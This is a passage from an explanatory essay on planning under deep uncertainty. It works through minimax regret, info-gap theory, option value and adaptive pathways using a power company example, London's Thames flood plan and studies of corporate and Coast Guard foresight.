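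In a 2015 follow-up, Evan Bloom compared more and less cautious triggers. Existing management missed its goals in 54 percent of the futures. Taking every measure regardless of conditions cut this to 11 percent, but wasted a lot of money if the river turned out to be full. One fairly cautious set of triggers missed the goals in 19 percent.

These percentages are shares of a list of futures that the analysts made, not probabilities. A list with more dry futures would have produced higher figures for the same river. Bloom did use probabilities in another part of the work, which mapped the best strategy for different odds of a severe decline in supply, without requiring anyone to agree on the actual odds. Once the chance of a severe decline reached roughly 30 percent, none of the packages was likely to be enough, and the region would need bigger changes such as new pricing or water markets.

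### Regret at the power company

Suppose the board has three plans and considers three levels of demand. The table shows what each plan would be worth at each level over the station's life, in millions of dollars, after all costs. The table treats the vote as a single decision and leaves out any value in waiting for more evidence.

| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
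| Build large | −400 | 200 | 900 |
| Build in stages | −100 | 250 | 600 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each plan does best in one future, so the board can't rule any of them out. It could choose the plan with the least bad worst case, but that rule would lead it not to build, however promising the other futures are.

Comparing plans by regret is less pessimistic. If demand is high, building in stages yields 600 and the large station yields 900, so building in stages has a regret of 300. The next table shows the regret for every case.

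| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build large | 400 | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| Build in stages | 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Do not build | 0 | 250 | 900 | 900 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1951, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The company would therefore build in stages, which would leave it at most $300 million worse off than if it had known which of the three levels of demand would occur.

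Officials like this rule because it gives them a clear procedure. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, note that such a procedure helps to avoid suspicions of favouritism when public decisions can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail. Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", every year to decide which reinforcements to its electricity network should go ahead.

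We can compare this with what the board would do if it had probabilities. Write P(low), P(medium) and P(high) for the chances of the three levels of demand. Building large has a higher expected value than building in stages when

−400 P(low) + 200 P(medium) + 900 P(high) > −100 P(low) + 250 P(medium) + 600 P(high).

Collecting the terms gives 300 P(high) > 300 P(low) + 50 P(medium), or

P(high) > P(low) + P(medium)/6.

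If the three levels are equally likely, building in stages has a slightly higher expected value, $250 million against $233 million. The large station is better if high demand is clearly more likely than low demand.

### The list of futures is an assumption

Suppose a board member points out that demand could be very high, because AI systems might spread much faster than the company expects. In that future, the large station would be worth 2,000, building in stages 900, and not building 0. The regrets would be 0, 1,100 and 2,000, so the largest regrets for the three plans become 400, 1,100 and 2,000. Under the minimax regret rule, the company would now build the large station.

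The board has learned nothing about how likely very high demand is, and its choice would flip whether the chance were one in two or one in a million. A board member who put the chances of low, medium and high demand at 40, 30 and 30 percent and chose by expected value would prefer building in stages, and would switch only if very high demand had a chance of more than about 4 percent. Under the minimax rule, people don't have to argue about probabilities, but they do have to argue about which futures belong on the list, and an unlikely future can determine the choice.

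A longer list of futures doesn't solve this. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examined how National Grid used 19 futures to advise the British government on how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Zachary proved that when planners choose a single quantity, and costs curve upwards on either side of the best amount, two of the futures are always enough to determine the answer. In this case both were minor variants, one with low demand and the other with a cold winter. They gave an answer of 47.8 gigawatts, and the other 17 futures could have changed a good deal without affecting it.

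The advice itself seems to have been sensible. Zachary assigned equal probabilities to the futures in several versions of the list and got answers between 47.7 and 48.1 gigawatts. The methods agreed because the futures were spread fairly evenly between the two extremes. The power company's fourth future is far from the other three, so its board can't count on the methods agreeing.

Under the minimax regret rule, adding a plan that would be rejected can also change which of the other plans is chosen. Suppose that, for the first three futures, a construction firm proposes a station twice the size, worth −1,000, −200 and 1,200. The board would reject it because its largest regret is 1,000. But it raises the best possible result under high demand from 900 to 1,200. This increases the largest regret from building in stages to 600, while that of the original large station stays at 400, so the board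 would switch to the original large station. Anderson and Zachary warn that a firm could exploit this by offering a plan that it expects the planners to reject. They also prove that any smooth rule based on regrets that avoids this problem must give the same choices as minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

They suggest that planners compromise by agreeing on a few statements about likelihood without giving a probability to every future. The power company's board might agree only that very high demand is at most a tenth as likely as high demand. It could then choose the plan with the smallest expected regret under the worst odds that this statement allows. For building in stages, the worst odds are ten parts high demand to one part very high, which gives an expected regret of (10 × 300 + 1,100) / 11, or about 373. The large station's figure is still 400, because the statement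 allows low demand to be certain. The board would therefore go back to building in stages, and would do so with any agreed limit below a seventh. Such a limit is much easier to discuss than a full set of probabilities, though some members may not accept even this.

Many RDM studies look for a plan with small regret in as many futures as possible, which gives one extreme case less weight than comparing plans by their worst regret does. But the result then depends on how many futures of each kind the analysts included. If the board counts any regret up to $300 million as small, building in stages has small regret in all three original futures and the large station in two. If the analysts add a future with very high demand, each plan has small regret in three of the four.

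Analysts may also vary the wrong things. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims criticised studies that used minimax methods to find cautious policies for central banks. The studies allowed for errors in a model's exact coefficients, but not in its treatment of larger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. They also left out the risk of a spiral of falling prices that a central bank could not stop. The power company could make a similar mistake by testing 10,000 futures in which data centres buy electricity from the grid, and none in which developers build their own generators.

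### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate instead of a list of futures. The planner decides what result would be good enough, then works out how far the world could differ from the estimate before each plan fell short. The plan that tolerates the largest difference is the most robust. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend choosing the most robust plan as a standard of rational choice when aiming for the highest expected value would be self-deception.

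In *Fooled by local robustness*, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, info-gap's most persistent critic, objects that the method measures robustness only around the best estimate, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. Suppose the company's best estimate of demand is 400 megawatts. One plan does well enough between 300 and 500 megawatts and nowhere else. Another does well enough anywhere from 0 to 2,000, except between 310 and 350. The first tolerates an error of 100 megawatts in either direction and the second only 50, so the first is more robust by the info-gap measure, although it fails over most of the range.

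The measure makes sense if people have good reason to think the truth is near their estimate, as engineers often do when they test a machine part. It is much less suitable for demand thirty years from now, because nobody knows how good the estimate is.

### The Bayesian objection

Many economists and philosophers think that people who avoid stating probabilities still rely on them implicitly. If the board cares about expected value and votes to build in stages, it is acting as if P(high) were no greater than P(low) + P(medium)/6. It might as well write this down and ask whether anyone believes it. If a member puts the chances of low, medium and high demand at 20, 40 and 40 percent, the large station has the higher expected value, at $360 million against $320 million for building in stages. Sims argues more generally that a reasonable-looking procedure may imply beliefs "that would be firmly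 rejected if they were made explicit". Sims accepts minimax calculations as a way to explore uncertainty, but not as a substitute for assessing it.

When a plan is chosen without agreed probabilities, researchers can still work out which probabilities would justify it. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, looked for a policy that would limit the damage whichever of four economic models was right. They then calculated the odds that would justify that policy, which strongly favoured one kind of model. In the British case, Zachary found that probabilities of 68 percent for the low-demand future and 32 percent for the cold winter would lead to the same 47.8 gigawatts. Presumably nobody at National Grid believed those were the only two possibilities, but many other sets of odds would give the same answer, including some quite ordinary ones.

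A vote is weaker evidence of the board's beliefs than the objection implies. A member might think high demand very likely and still vote to build in stages, because losing $400 million would ruin the company, while gaining an extra $300 million would merely be pleasant. A Bayesian can account for this difference in values by giving large losses more weight, but then we can infer from the vote only that some combination of odds and values supports the plan.

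A plan that limits the worst case may not have the lowest expected cost under any probabilities. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, the first of three plans costs 4, 3 and 3 in three possible futures, the second costs 0, 5 and 2, and the third costs 5, 0 and 0. The first has the smallest worst cost and the smallest worst regret. But the other two cost an average of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is less than the first plan costs in each future. So whatever the probabilities, at least one of them has a lower expected cost than the first. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore never choose the first plan, though it might still suit someone who cares only about limiting the worst case.

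The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and choose by expected value. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain why supporters of RDM resist this advice. The plan that looks best on someone's best guess might be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence just as well. It seems wiser to prefer a plan that does well under most of the probabilities the evidence allows.

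But "most" requires some way of counting. Suppose the board gives equal weight to every possible set of odds for low, medium and high demand. Building in stages has the highest expected value for 53 percent of them, the large station for 43 percent and not building for 4 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a count is itself a probability distribution over sets of odds. If it is, averaging over it yields a single set of odds, which the board said it did not have. They suggest that the count might avoid this problem if the evidence doesn't single out one correct set of odds, because then it cannot be the probability that any particular set is correct. They admit that this does not fit well with RDM researchers' habit of calling the probabilities "unknown", and that it does not help when people count futures instead of odds.

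Counting how often each plan is best can mislead when two plans are similar. If the company listed two slightly different ways of building in stages, they would split the 53 percent between them, and the large station would come first with 43 percent. Counting how often each plan is good enough avoids this, since both versions can be acceptable under the same odds. If the board wants an expected value of at least $100 million, building in stages is acceptable for 84 percent of the possible odds and the large station for 68 percent. But the threshold is another judgement, and it can change the ranking. If the board wants $500 million, the large station is acceptable for 18 percent of the possible odds and building in stages for 4 percent.

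The board doesn't need to agree on one set of odds, though the Bayesians are right that it should be open about odds where its choice depends on them. In a 2000 study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology in 1,611 futures. Every future matched the economic record of the previous fifty years, yet their emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers plotted the probability of serious climate damage against the probability that markets would be slow to adopt new technology. The tax alone did better where both probabilities were low, and the combination did better over most of the rest of the plot. A computer search then found no futures that contradicted this result, though it covered only those their model could produce. Lempert (2025) still uses the study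 in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* to show how the method works.

The power company can do the same with its original three futures. One director puts the chances of low, medium and high demand at 50, 30 and 20 percent, and another at 30, 40 and 30. Building in stages has a higher expected value than building large under both sets of odds. A third director, with 20, 30 and 50, favours the large station. The choice between those two plans depends mainly on whether high demand is more likely than low demand, and anyone who thinks it isn't has no reason to prefer the large station on expected value. The directors may never agree on that, but they can stop arguing about the rest. Not building has the highest expected value only if the chance of low demand exceeds about 71 percent, and none of the three puts it that high.

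## When is it better to wait for evidence, and when to act first?

The comparison of the power company's plans assumed that the board votes once, with what it knows that day. If the site's owner offered to hold it for another year, the board could vote after seeing a year of readings from the first data centre. Whether it should accept the offer depends on what the delay would cost and how much more the company would learn.

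### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, set out the economic case for waiting by studying development that destroys something people cannot replace. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. If planners wait, they can still build the road later, but once they build it, they cannot get the forest back. A planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and compares the totals misses this difference. Henry proved that planners who use this method take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

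Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better knowledge. Environmental economists call it "quasi-option value" because they already use "option value" for something else. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that people could clear for farming. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in both cases.

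If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest for ever is worth 190 on average. Someone who waits to find out can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, which is worth 230 on average. A study that compares only clearing the forest now with keeping it for ever therefore undervalues the forest by 40.

Waiting for evidence helps only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn before taking it. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

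Few studies estimate how large option value is in practice, and their results disagree. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about improving the water in an Iowa lake, 158 people valued losing a year in which to learn more at over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements.

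### What a year's delay is worth to the power company

Suppose demand will be either low or high, with equal chances. As before, building the large station now yields −$400 million if demand is low and $900 million if it is high, an average of $250 million. If the company waits a year and then builds, it loses $150 million through missed sales and higher construction costs. If it waits and doesn't build, it loses nothing.

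Suppose first that the year's evidence shows for certain which future is coming. The company builds only if demand will be high, so waiting yields 750 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 375, which is 125 more than building now. With evidence this good, the company should wait as long as the delay costs less than 400.

Real evidence is sometimes wrong. Let q be the probability that the signal is right, whichever future is coming, and suppose the company builds only when the signal says "high". If demand will be high, the company builds with probability q and earns 750. If demand will be low, it builds by mistake with probability 1 − q and loses 550. The value of waiting is then

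½ × q × 750 − ½ × (1 − q) × 550 = 650q − 275.

This exceeds 250 only if q is more than 525/650, or about 0.81.

| What the company learns in the year | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|
| A signal that is always right | 375 |
| A signal that is right 90 percent of the time | 310 |
| A signal that is right 80 percent of the time | 245 |
| A signal that is right 70 percent of the time | 180 |
| Nothing, and it builds anyway | 100 |

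A signal that is right 70 percent of the time is useful to a company that has already waited, since following it yields 180 and ignoring it yields 100. But it isn't worth waiting for, because building at once yields 250.

The value of the delay therefore depends on whether the company can test its assumption about demand within the year. For a year of meter readings, 81 percent is a high standard. The company also has to estimate q, and it has few earlier data centres to base the estimate on.

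The directors also disagree about the odds. A director who gives high demand a 60 percent chance would wait only for a signal with q above 0.90, because waiting would probably just delay a profitable station. One who gives it a 40 percent chance would wait for any signal with q above 0.71. But if both think a year of readings would be right at most 70 percent of the time, they can rule out waiting without agreeing on the odds.

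### When waiting is irreversible too

In this example, only building is hard to undo, but in other cases delay can also close off choices. The OECD notes that people cannot recover money they have spent on cutting emissions, but also cannot easily reverse the warming that happens while they wait for better science. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay often gradually reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes means missing the chance to act. Waiting can be better only for someone who expects to know more later, or expects the action to do more good then.

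The economics is also less settled than the forest example suggests. It is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. When people can choose how much to do, the prospect of learning may make them more cautious now, or less cautious because they expect to respond better later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of better science should lead people to cut their use of a possibly toxic substance early only if their prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly uncertainty makes people put something aside. They call such conditions restrictive but plausible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the 1974 result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails if people are very unwilling to consume less in one period to have more in another.

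New technologies pose a harder version of the problem, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and people's habits have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and the version in AI policy is called the "evidence dilemma".

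Collingridge's dilemma and the argument for waiting apply to different situations. Henry's planners control the road, so the forest stays as it is until they decide. But companies and customers keep adopting a new technology while a government waits for evidence about it. Haasnoot and colleagues summarise Collingridge's advice as making correctable decisions, monitoring the effects extensively, and staying flexible. That leaves open how planners can tell when to correct a decision.

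### Deciding in time for the next measure

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, is largely about when to act and when to wait. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) recall that it began in the Netherlands, after officials had to revise regulations and update plans because of a new generation of climate scenarios. Researchers wanted a method that depended less on any one set of scenarios, so they decided to ask first how much change a measure can withstand, and only then when that much change might come. If a dike can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, that limit stays the same even if new scenarios change the date when the sea is expected to reach it.

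A measure reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets its goal. The planners estimate each measure's tipping point and work out which other measures could take over. They draw the result like a metro map, where each measure is a line, each tipping point is a terminus, and transfer stations show where planners can switch measures.

In the 2013 paper's example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can choose among four actions. Actions A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B works for only about five more years. Action C works for the rest of the century in all but one scenario, in which planners would have to switch to another action. A scorecard beside the map of possible routes lists each route's costs and side effects. Planners can then see which early steps leave the most routes open.

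Most measures take time to start working, so the decision has to come before the tipping point. Suppose the power company's existing stations can serve 1,000 megawatts and a new unit takes four years to build. If demand grows by 50 megawatts a year, the company must order the unit when demand reaches 800. If demand grows by 100 a year, it must order at 600. At 700 megawatts, the company either has two years to spare or is already a year late, depending on the growth rate. The trigger depends on an assumption about how fast demand will grow, which the company cannot fully test in advance. It can set the trigger for the fastest growth it considers plausible, but then it will often build too early.

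Planners also want some warning before the last safe moment to decide. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) compare two sources of warning. Indicators of causes, such as sea level, often show a change sooner and more clearly. Indicators of results, such as flood damage, also respond to many other things, but officials may find them more convincing because they concern the harm the plan is meant to prevent.

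Some changes are hard to detect. Haasnoot and colleagues note in the 2013 paper that the highest river flows vary so much from year to year that a short record can hardly show whether the climate is changing them. Sea level, land use and population change more gradually and are easier to follow. Earlier signals are usually weaker, so planners who want more time to build may have to accept a lower q.

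Keeping a route open can also require action now. The 2013 paper uses the example of the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the fresh water the Netherlands uses in dry periods. Raising the lake's level would store more water but seemed unnecessary before about 2080. It will stay possible only if people don't build in the way, so the example plan includes rules about building outside the dikes. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the case heavily and offer it only as an illustration.

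### London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan puts the same idea into practice. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has kept storm surges out of the city since the 1980s, but it will protect London less well as the sea rises. The planners' central estimate was a 0.9-metre rise in extreme water levels by 2100. Their worst case was 4.2 metres, which they lowered to 2.7 after further research. The options include improving the barrier, storing flood water on marshes, and building a new barrier downstream.

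The plan doesn't yet specify which of these options to use, because they all begin with the same work. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, gives the thresholds for the next steps. The table shows water levels that a flood has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching in any year, measured from Britain's standard reference height.

| Measure | Complete it before | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
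|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | The level at Southend, on the coast, exceeds 5.24 metres | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier | The level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 metres | 2070 | 2070 |

The limit is 50 closures because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates and keep them reliable. Higher walls upstream would let engineers leave the gates open for more high tides.

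The plan keeps its thresholds fixed but changes its dates as evidence comes in. According to *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Environment Agency, the public body in charge of the plan, checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full update came in 2023. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, so the 2070 deadline stayed. But the barrier was closing more often, which was a reason to raise the upstream defences sooner.

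The other large change, which had little to do with the sea, was to allow more time for planning. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for choosing the future of the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The work still has to be finished by 2070, so the time allowed for it grew from 20 years to 30. The agency also increased the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Under the original estimates, the decision could have come too late even with perfect monitoring of the sea.

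Keeping options open can also tie up land. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses one, it needs rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where land is in high demand. Choosing earlier would free some of that land, but the agency would have less evidence to guide its choice.

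London suits this method unusually well because the sea rises slowly, people can measure the rise, and the options share their first steps. In the planners' analysis, the worst case changed which long-term option looked best, but not what to do immediately. The power company is less able to wait, because demand from data centres could double in the time it takes to build a station, and it has to choose between one unit and two at the start.

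### Evidence that comes only from acting

In the examples so far, evidence arrives whether or not anyone acts. The sea rises whatever the agency decides, and the data centre's meter runs whether or not the company builds. In other cases, people learn only by trying something. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier shows that the usual argument for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces new information.

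The power company would be in this position if developers committed only once they saw a station going up. A year's delay would then produce no signal, and waiting would be worth 100 at most. The staged plan from the earlier tables would lose 100 under low demand and make 600 under high demand, which averages 250, the same as building large. It would also produce evidence, and the company could lose only a quarter as much as it could by building large.

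*The Learning Trap*, a July 2026 essay, uses simulations to study what happens to a decision-maker who will not act without good evidence. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and Dan Pandori, a software engineer, directed the work and reproduced the results. The essay responds to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that people understand the very long-run effects of their actions too poorly to say which actions are better for the world as a whole. *The Learning Trap* accepts his argument for single decisions without feedback, but not for repeated decisions.

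In the first of its three models, a simulated agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth zero. The average value of a project is also zero, so about half of them do harm. Each time the agent tries a project, it gets a noisy reading of the project's value. The simulation compares these agents over 300 runs:

- One starts with definite probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. It earned about 661 on average.
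- One has only a wide range of estimates for each project and chooses at random among the options that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It earned about 670, and the small difference from the first was chance.
- One has the same wide range, but tries a project only if even its lowest estimate is above zero. It earned nothing, because it never acted in any run.
- One picks projects at random throughout. It ended up close to zero.

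The cautious agent is stuck because it won't act without evidence and can only get evidence by acting. Its lowest starting estimate for every project is −1.5, and only a trial can change that estimate. This follows from the setup, so the 300 runs weren't needed to show it. The second agent's results are more informative, because it started out just as uncertain but had narrowed eleven options to fewer than two, on average, after 100 steps.

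The second model removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. This result was also guaranteed, because the guesses were unrelated to the truth, but the essay uses it to concede that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The third model is closest to the board's problem. An agent can stay in a familiar field, which yields 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one, which yields 2 per step if it is good but causes a single loss of 50 and sends the agent back if it is bad. One visit reveals which it is. Over T steps, a good discovery gains about T and a bad one loses about 50, so exploring is worthwhile if the chance of a good field is above roughly 50/(50 + T). The essay's thresholds are 84 percent for 10 steps, 34 percent for 100 and 9 percent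 for 500. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 15 and 90 percent should therefore explore if it has 500 steps left, and it doesn't need a more precise estimate to decide.

DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, only denied that concern for the whole world favours any option over another, and Pandori largely accepted this. DiGiovanni also objected that nobody knows how many steps remain. With 10 steps instead of 500, the same agent could not tell whether to explore. Becoming aware of some new considerations is also much easier than becoming aware of all those that decide whether an action does good or harm, but in the model one visit settles everything, which amounts to assuming that q is 1. Pandori thinks that better short-term predictions would tell us something about the long term, and says that he and DiGiovanni disagree mainly about the facts. The simulations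 can't resolve that disagreement, and the essay says that its models are far simpler than any real decision.

The size of the loss matters just as much. An agent in the first model can drop a harmful project at any time, and an agent in the third never loses more than 50. If a bad field meant a loss of 5,000, exploring for 500 steps would be worthwhile only if the chance of a good one were above about 91 percent. The argument for acting first is strong when a trial is small and people can learn a lot from it. The power company's first unit would limit the loss to $100 million, but a few years of running it would reveal little about demand in 2045.

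## Do these methods make for better plans?

If the power company builds in stages and the station is making money ten years later, that doesn't show that the planning method helped. The directors might have built in stages without it, or earned more from a plan they rejected. Dewar and colleagues accepted in 1993 that following one plan over time proves nothing about the method behind it unless a competing plan is carried out alongside it. An army can't easily carry out two plans at once, so they proposed asking instead whether planners find the method useful. By that measure they called Assumption-Based Planning a success, because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it and others were studying it.

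A method can be popular with planners without doing them any good. *Creating Value Through Foresight* (Vecchiato, 2014) reports that by the 1980s almost half of the largest American industrial companies used techniques for studying the future, yet academics still doubted that these improved long-term performance. Supporters answered that foresight does not have to predict events to prepare companies to respond to them. That is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a company may go years without facing the kind of surprise it has prepared for.

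Even researchers who had rival plans to compare would need many of them. Suppose a good method raises a plan's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would have to follow nearly 400 plans made with the method and as many made without it.

Most researchers have therefore looked for effects that appear sooner. Some test whether people consider more possibilities or admit more doubt. Others test whether people make different choices, and a few test whether the results are better. People can consider more futures and still do what they would have done anyway, and a new choice can turn out worse than the old one.

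### Experiments on judgement

When people give a range that they think almost certainly contains some unknown quantity, such as next year's sales, the range tends to be too narrow. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that people gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. He thought scenarios counter one bias with another. People find a detailed story more believable than they should, so they take seriously some outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

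This is evidence of wider thinking, but wider ranges help only if they contain the truth more often and are still narrow enough to use. A director who expects data centres to need between 350 and 450 megawatts may be overconfident, but a range of 0 to 5,000 megawatts, though probably right, is too wide to use for ordering turbines.

In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different bias, the framing effect: people often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains rather than losses. A board might approve a station with "a 60 percent chance of paying for itself" and reject one with "a 40 percent chance of never doing so". In an experiment with management students, working through a scenario process reduced this effect. This result is closer to a change in choices, because framing affects what people decide. However, the students had no budgets or careers at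 stake, and people can make the same mistake under both descriptions.

A 2015 experiment by Shardul Phadnis and others gave senior transport experts a realistic decision. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, the experts at first strongly favoured building large freight projects immediately. After considering four scenarios for freight, they moved towards more flexible plans, such as setting aside money for particular regions and building some big projects in stages.

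The scenarios therefore seem to have changed what the experts recommended, but this does not show that the new advice was better. In the power company's case, building in stages earns $300 million less than the large station if demand is high. Showing people four very different futures will make flexibility look attractive, perhaps even when the flexible plan costs more than it is worth. To find out whether the experts' advice improved, researchers would have to follow the freight projects for decades, and they would still not know how the rejected ones would have performed.

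### Companies that prepare for the future

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum came closer to measuring better results in a 2018 study of fewer than a hundred large companies. They assessed how prepared each company was in 2008 and how it performed in 2015. They counted a company as prepared if its foresight work matched its needs, which were greater in a fast-changing industry. The prepared companies were 33 percent more profitable than average, and the growth in their market value was 200 percent higher.

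These differences are large, and because preparation was measured seven years before performance, success in 2015 cannot have caused the preparation. But a third factor may have caused both. A well-run company may be good at foresight and also at hiring, pricing and controlling costs. A company that was already profitable in 2008 could also afford a foresight team, and may have stayed profitable for unrelated reasons.

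Another problem is that the study divides fewer than a hundred companies into groups, so a few exceptional share prices can change a group's average. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of how much foresight each company needed. I expect good preparation helped these companies, but the study can't show how much of the 33 percent came from it.

The consulting firm BCG surveyed 500 organisations for a 2026 article by Backler, Iny and Turner, *What Companies that Excel at Strategic Foresight Do Differently*. The article also associates preparation with higher profits and faster growth in market value. It reports that foresight exercises are common, but most are simple and patchy, or rarely change decisions, and managers rely heavily on intuition.

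BCG sells this kind of work, so it gains if readers believe that successful companies do foresight well and most others do it badly. Managers surveyed after a good year may also remember their planning as better than it was. The finding that few exercises change decisions is easier to believe, since it matches what planners at Shell and elsewhere reported themselves.

### A long-running programme at the Coast Guard

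The US Coast Guard has used scenarios since 1998, so its programme is one of the best places to look for lasting effects. It began as Long View and became Project Evergreen in 2003. According to Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen*, the exercise runs on a four-year cycle, timed so that each commandant, the head of the service, can choose a new set of scenarios.

For his Harvard Business School doctoral dissertation, *Learning from the Future*, Scoblic (2020) made a qualitative study of the Coast Guard's Evergreen programme. He concluded that the exercises helped the Coast Guard both to develop long-term strategy and to act in the present, which managers often treat as competing uses of their time. He calls the programme "scrappy foresight", meaning that imagination can be a useful strategic resource without costing much.

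Foresight work has plausibly changed at least one decision. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits it with the Coast Guard's decision in 2005 to put more emphasis on preparing for Arctic missions. The work had suggested that melting ice would open new sea passages and that countries would compete over them. We do not know whether the Coast Guard would have made the same decision without the exercise, since its officers could also have learned about the melting ice from news reports.

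CNAS's *The Coast Guard* (2022), a report from a Washington think tank, is much less favourable. It quotes a RAND research centre's 2020 conclusion that the service's planning activities "generally lack obvious connections to any structured, systematic strategic foresight activities". RAND found no robust link between Evergreen and the documents the Coast Guard uses to set its budget.

The CNAS report also scored eight Coast Guard strategy documents for signs of strategic thinking, such as linking the past, present and future. None scored more than 3 out of 15, while a Marine Corps planning document scored 15. About two-thirds of the tasks in the Coast Guard's documents concerned how to use existing resources, compared with 5 percent in the Marine Corps document.

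This comparison is less damning than it looks. One person did the scoring, and chose the Marine Corps document because that service had recently made radical changes. A more ordinary document would have been fairer. RAND's finding is stronger evidence that Evergreen had little influence on formal plans, but it doesn't contradict Scoblic outright, because an officer may make a better decision after a scenario workshop without mentioning the workshop in a budget request.

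The U.S. Coast Guard's own account of Evergreen partly supports both views. Its staff describe the programme as a strategic success on many levels, but found that introducing polished strategy statements into the organisation failed more often than it succeeded. They thought acting with a long-term purpose mattered at least as much as having an insightful plan, and that acting this way took time and a willingness to resist present demands.

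It is even harder to show that these methods improve results. According to CNAS, the US government's audit office found in 2016 that the Coast Guard could not tell whether its actions in the Arctic were working, because it had no measures of their effect. The Coast Guard hired a contractor in 2019 to help develop some, but the auditors' recommendations were still open in 2022. So even if Evergreen did lead to the new emphasis on the Arctic, nobody could tell whether that change helped the Coast Guard.

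The programme has at least lasted. Shapiro (2025), in *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*, reports new studies of space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war.

### Why scenario work often fades

Many programmes do not last that long. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a large American transport company whose managers wrote scenarios about electric lorries. The discussions were lively, but the managers were reluctant to take the results to top executives. One senior engineer explained that the managers were used to arguing from evidence and data, and that their scenarios "may come across as fiction rather than solid future planning".

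The planning team at a water utility in a large American city wrote scenarios about supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another scenario exercise ten years later to support the utility's aim of becoming carbon neutral by 2050, few people wanted to take part.

In both cases some people thought more widely but did not persuade those who made the decisions. Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend connecting scenarios with flexible investments, regular monitoring and the organisation's ordinary way of making decisions. For example, the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts judge the relevance of about 20 signs of change every quarter. They noticed that companies were slower than expected to adopt radio tags for tracking goods, so the agency adjusted its plans sooner than it otherwise would have.

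The fullest example given is a chemical producer, under the pseudonym Alchemy. Around 2011, with managers from 18 business units, it wrote four scenarios for its supply chain across 13 countries in Asia and the Pacific. It tested its strategy against all four and gave priority to projects that would work in several of them. By mid-2014, those projects were advancing smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario.

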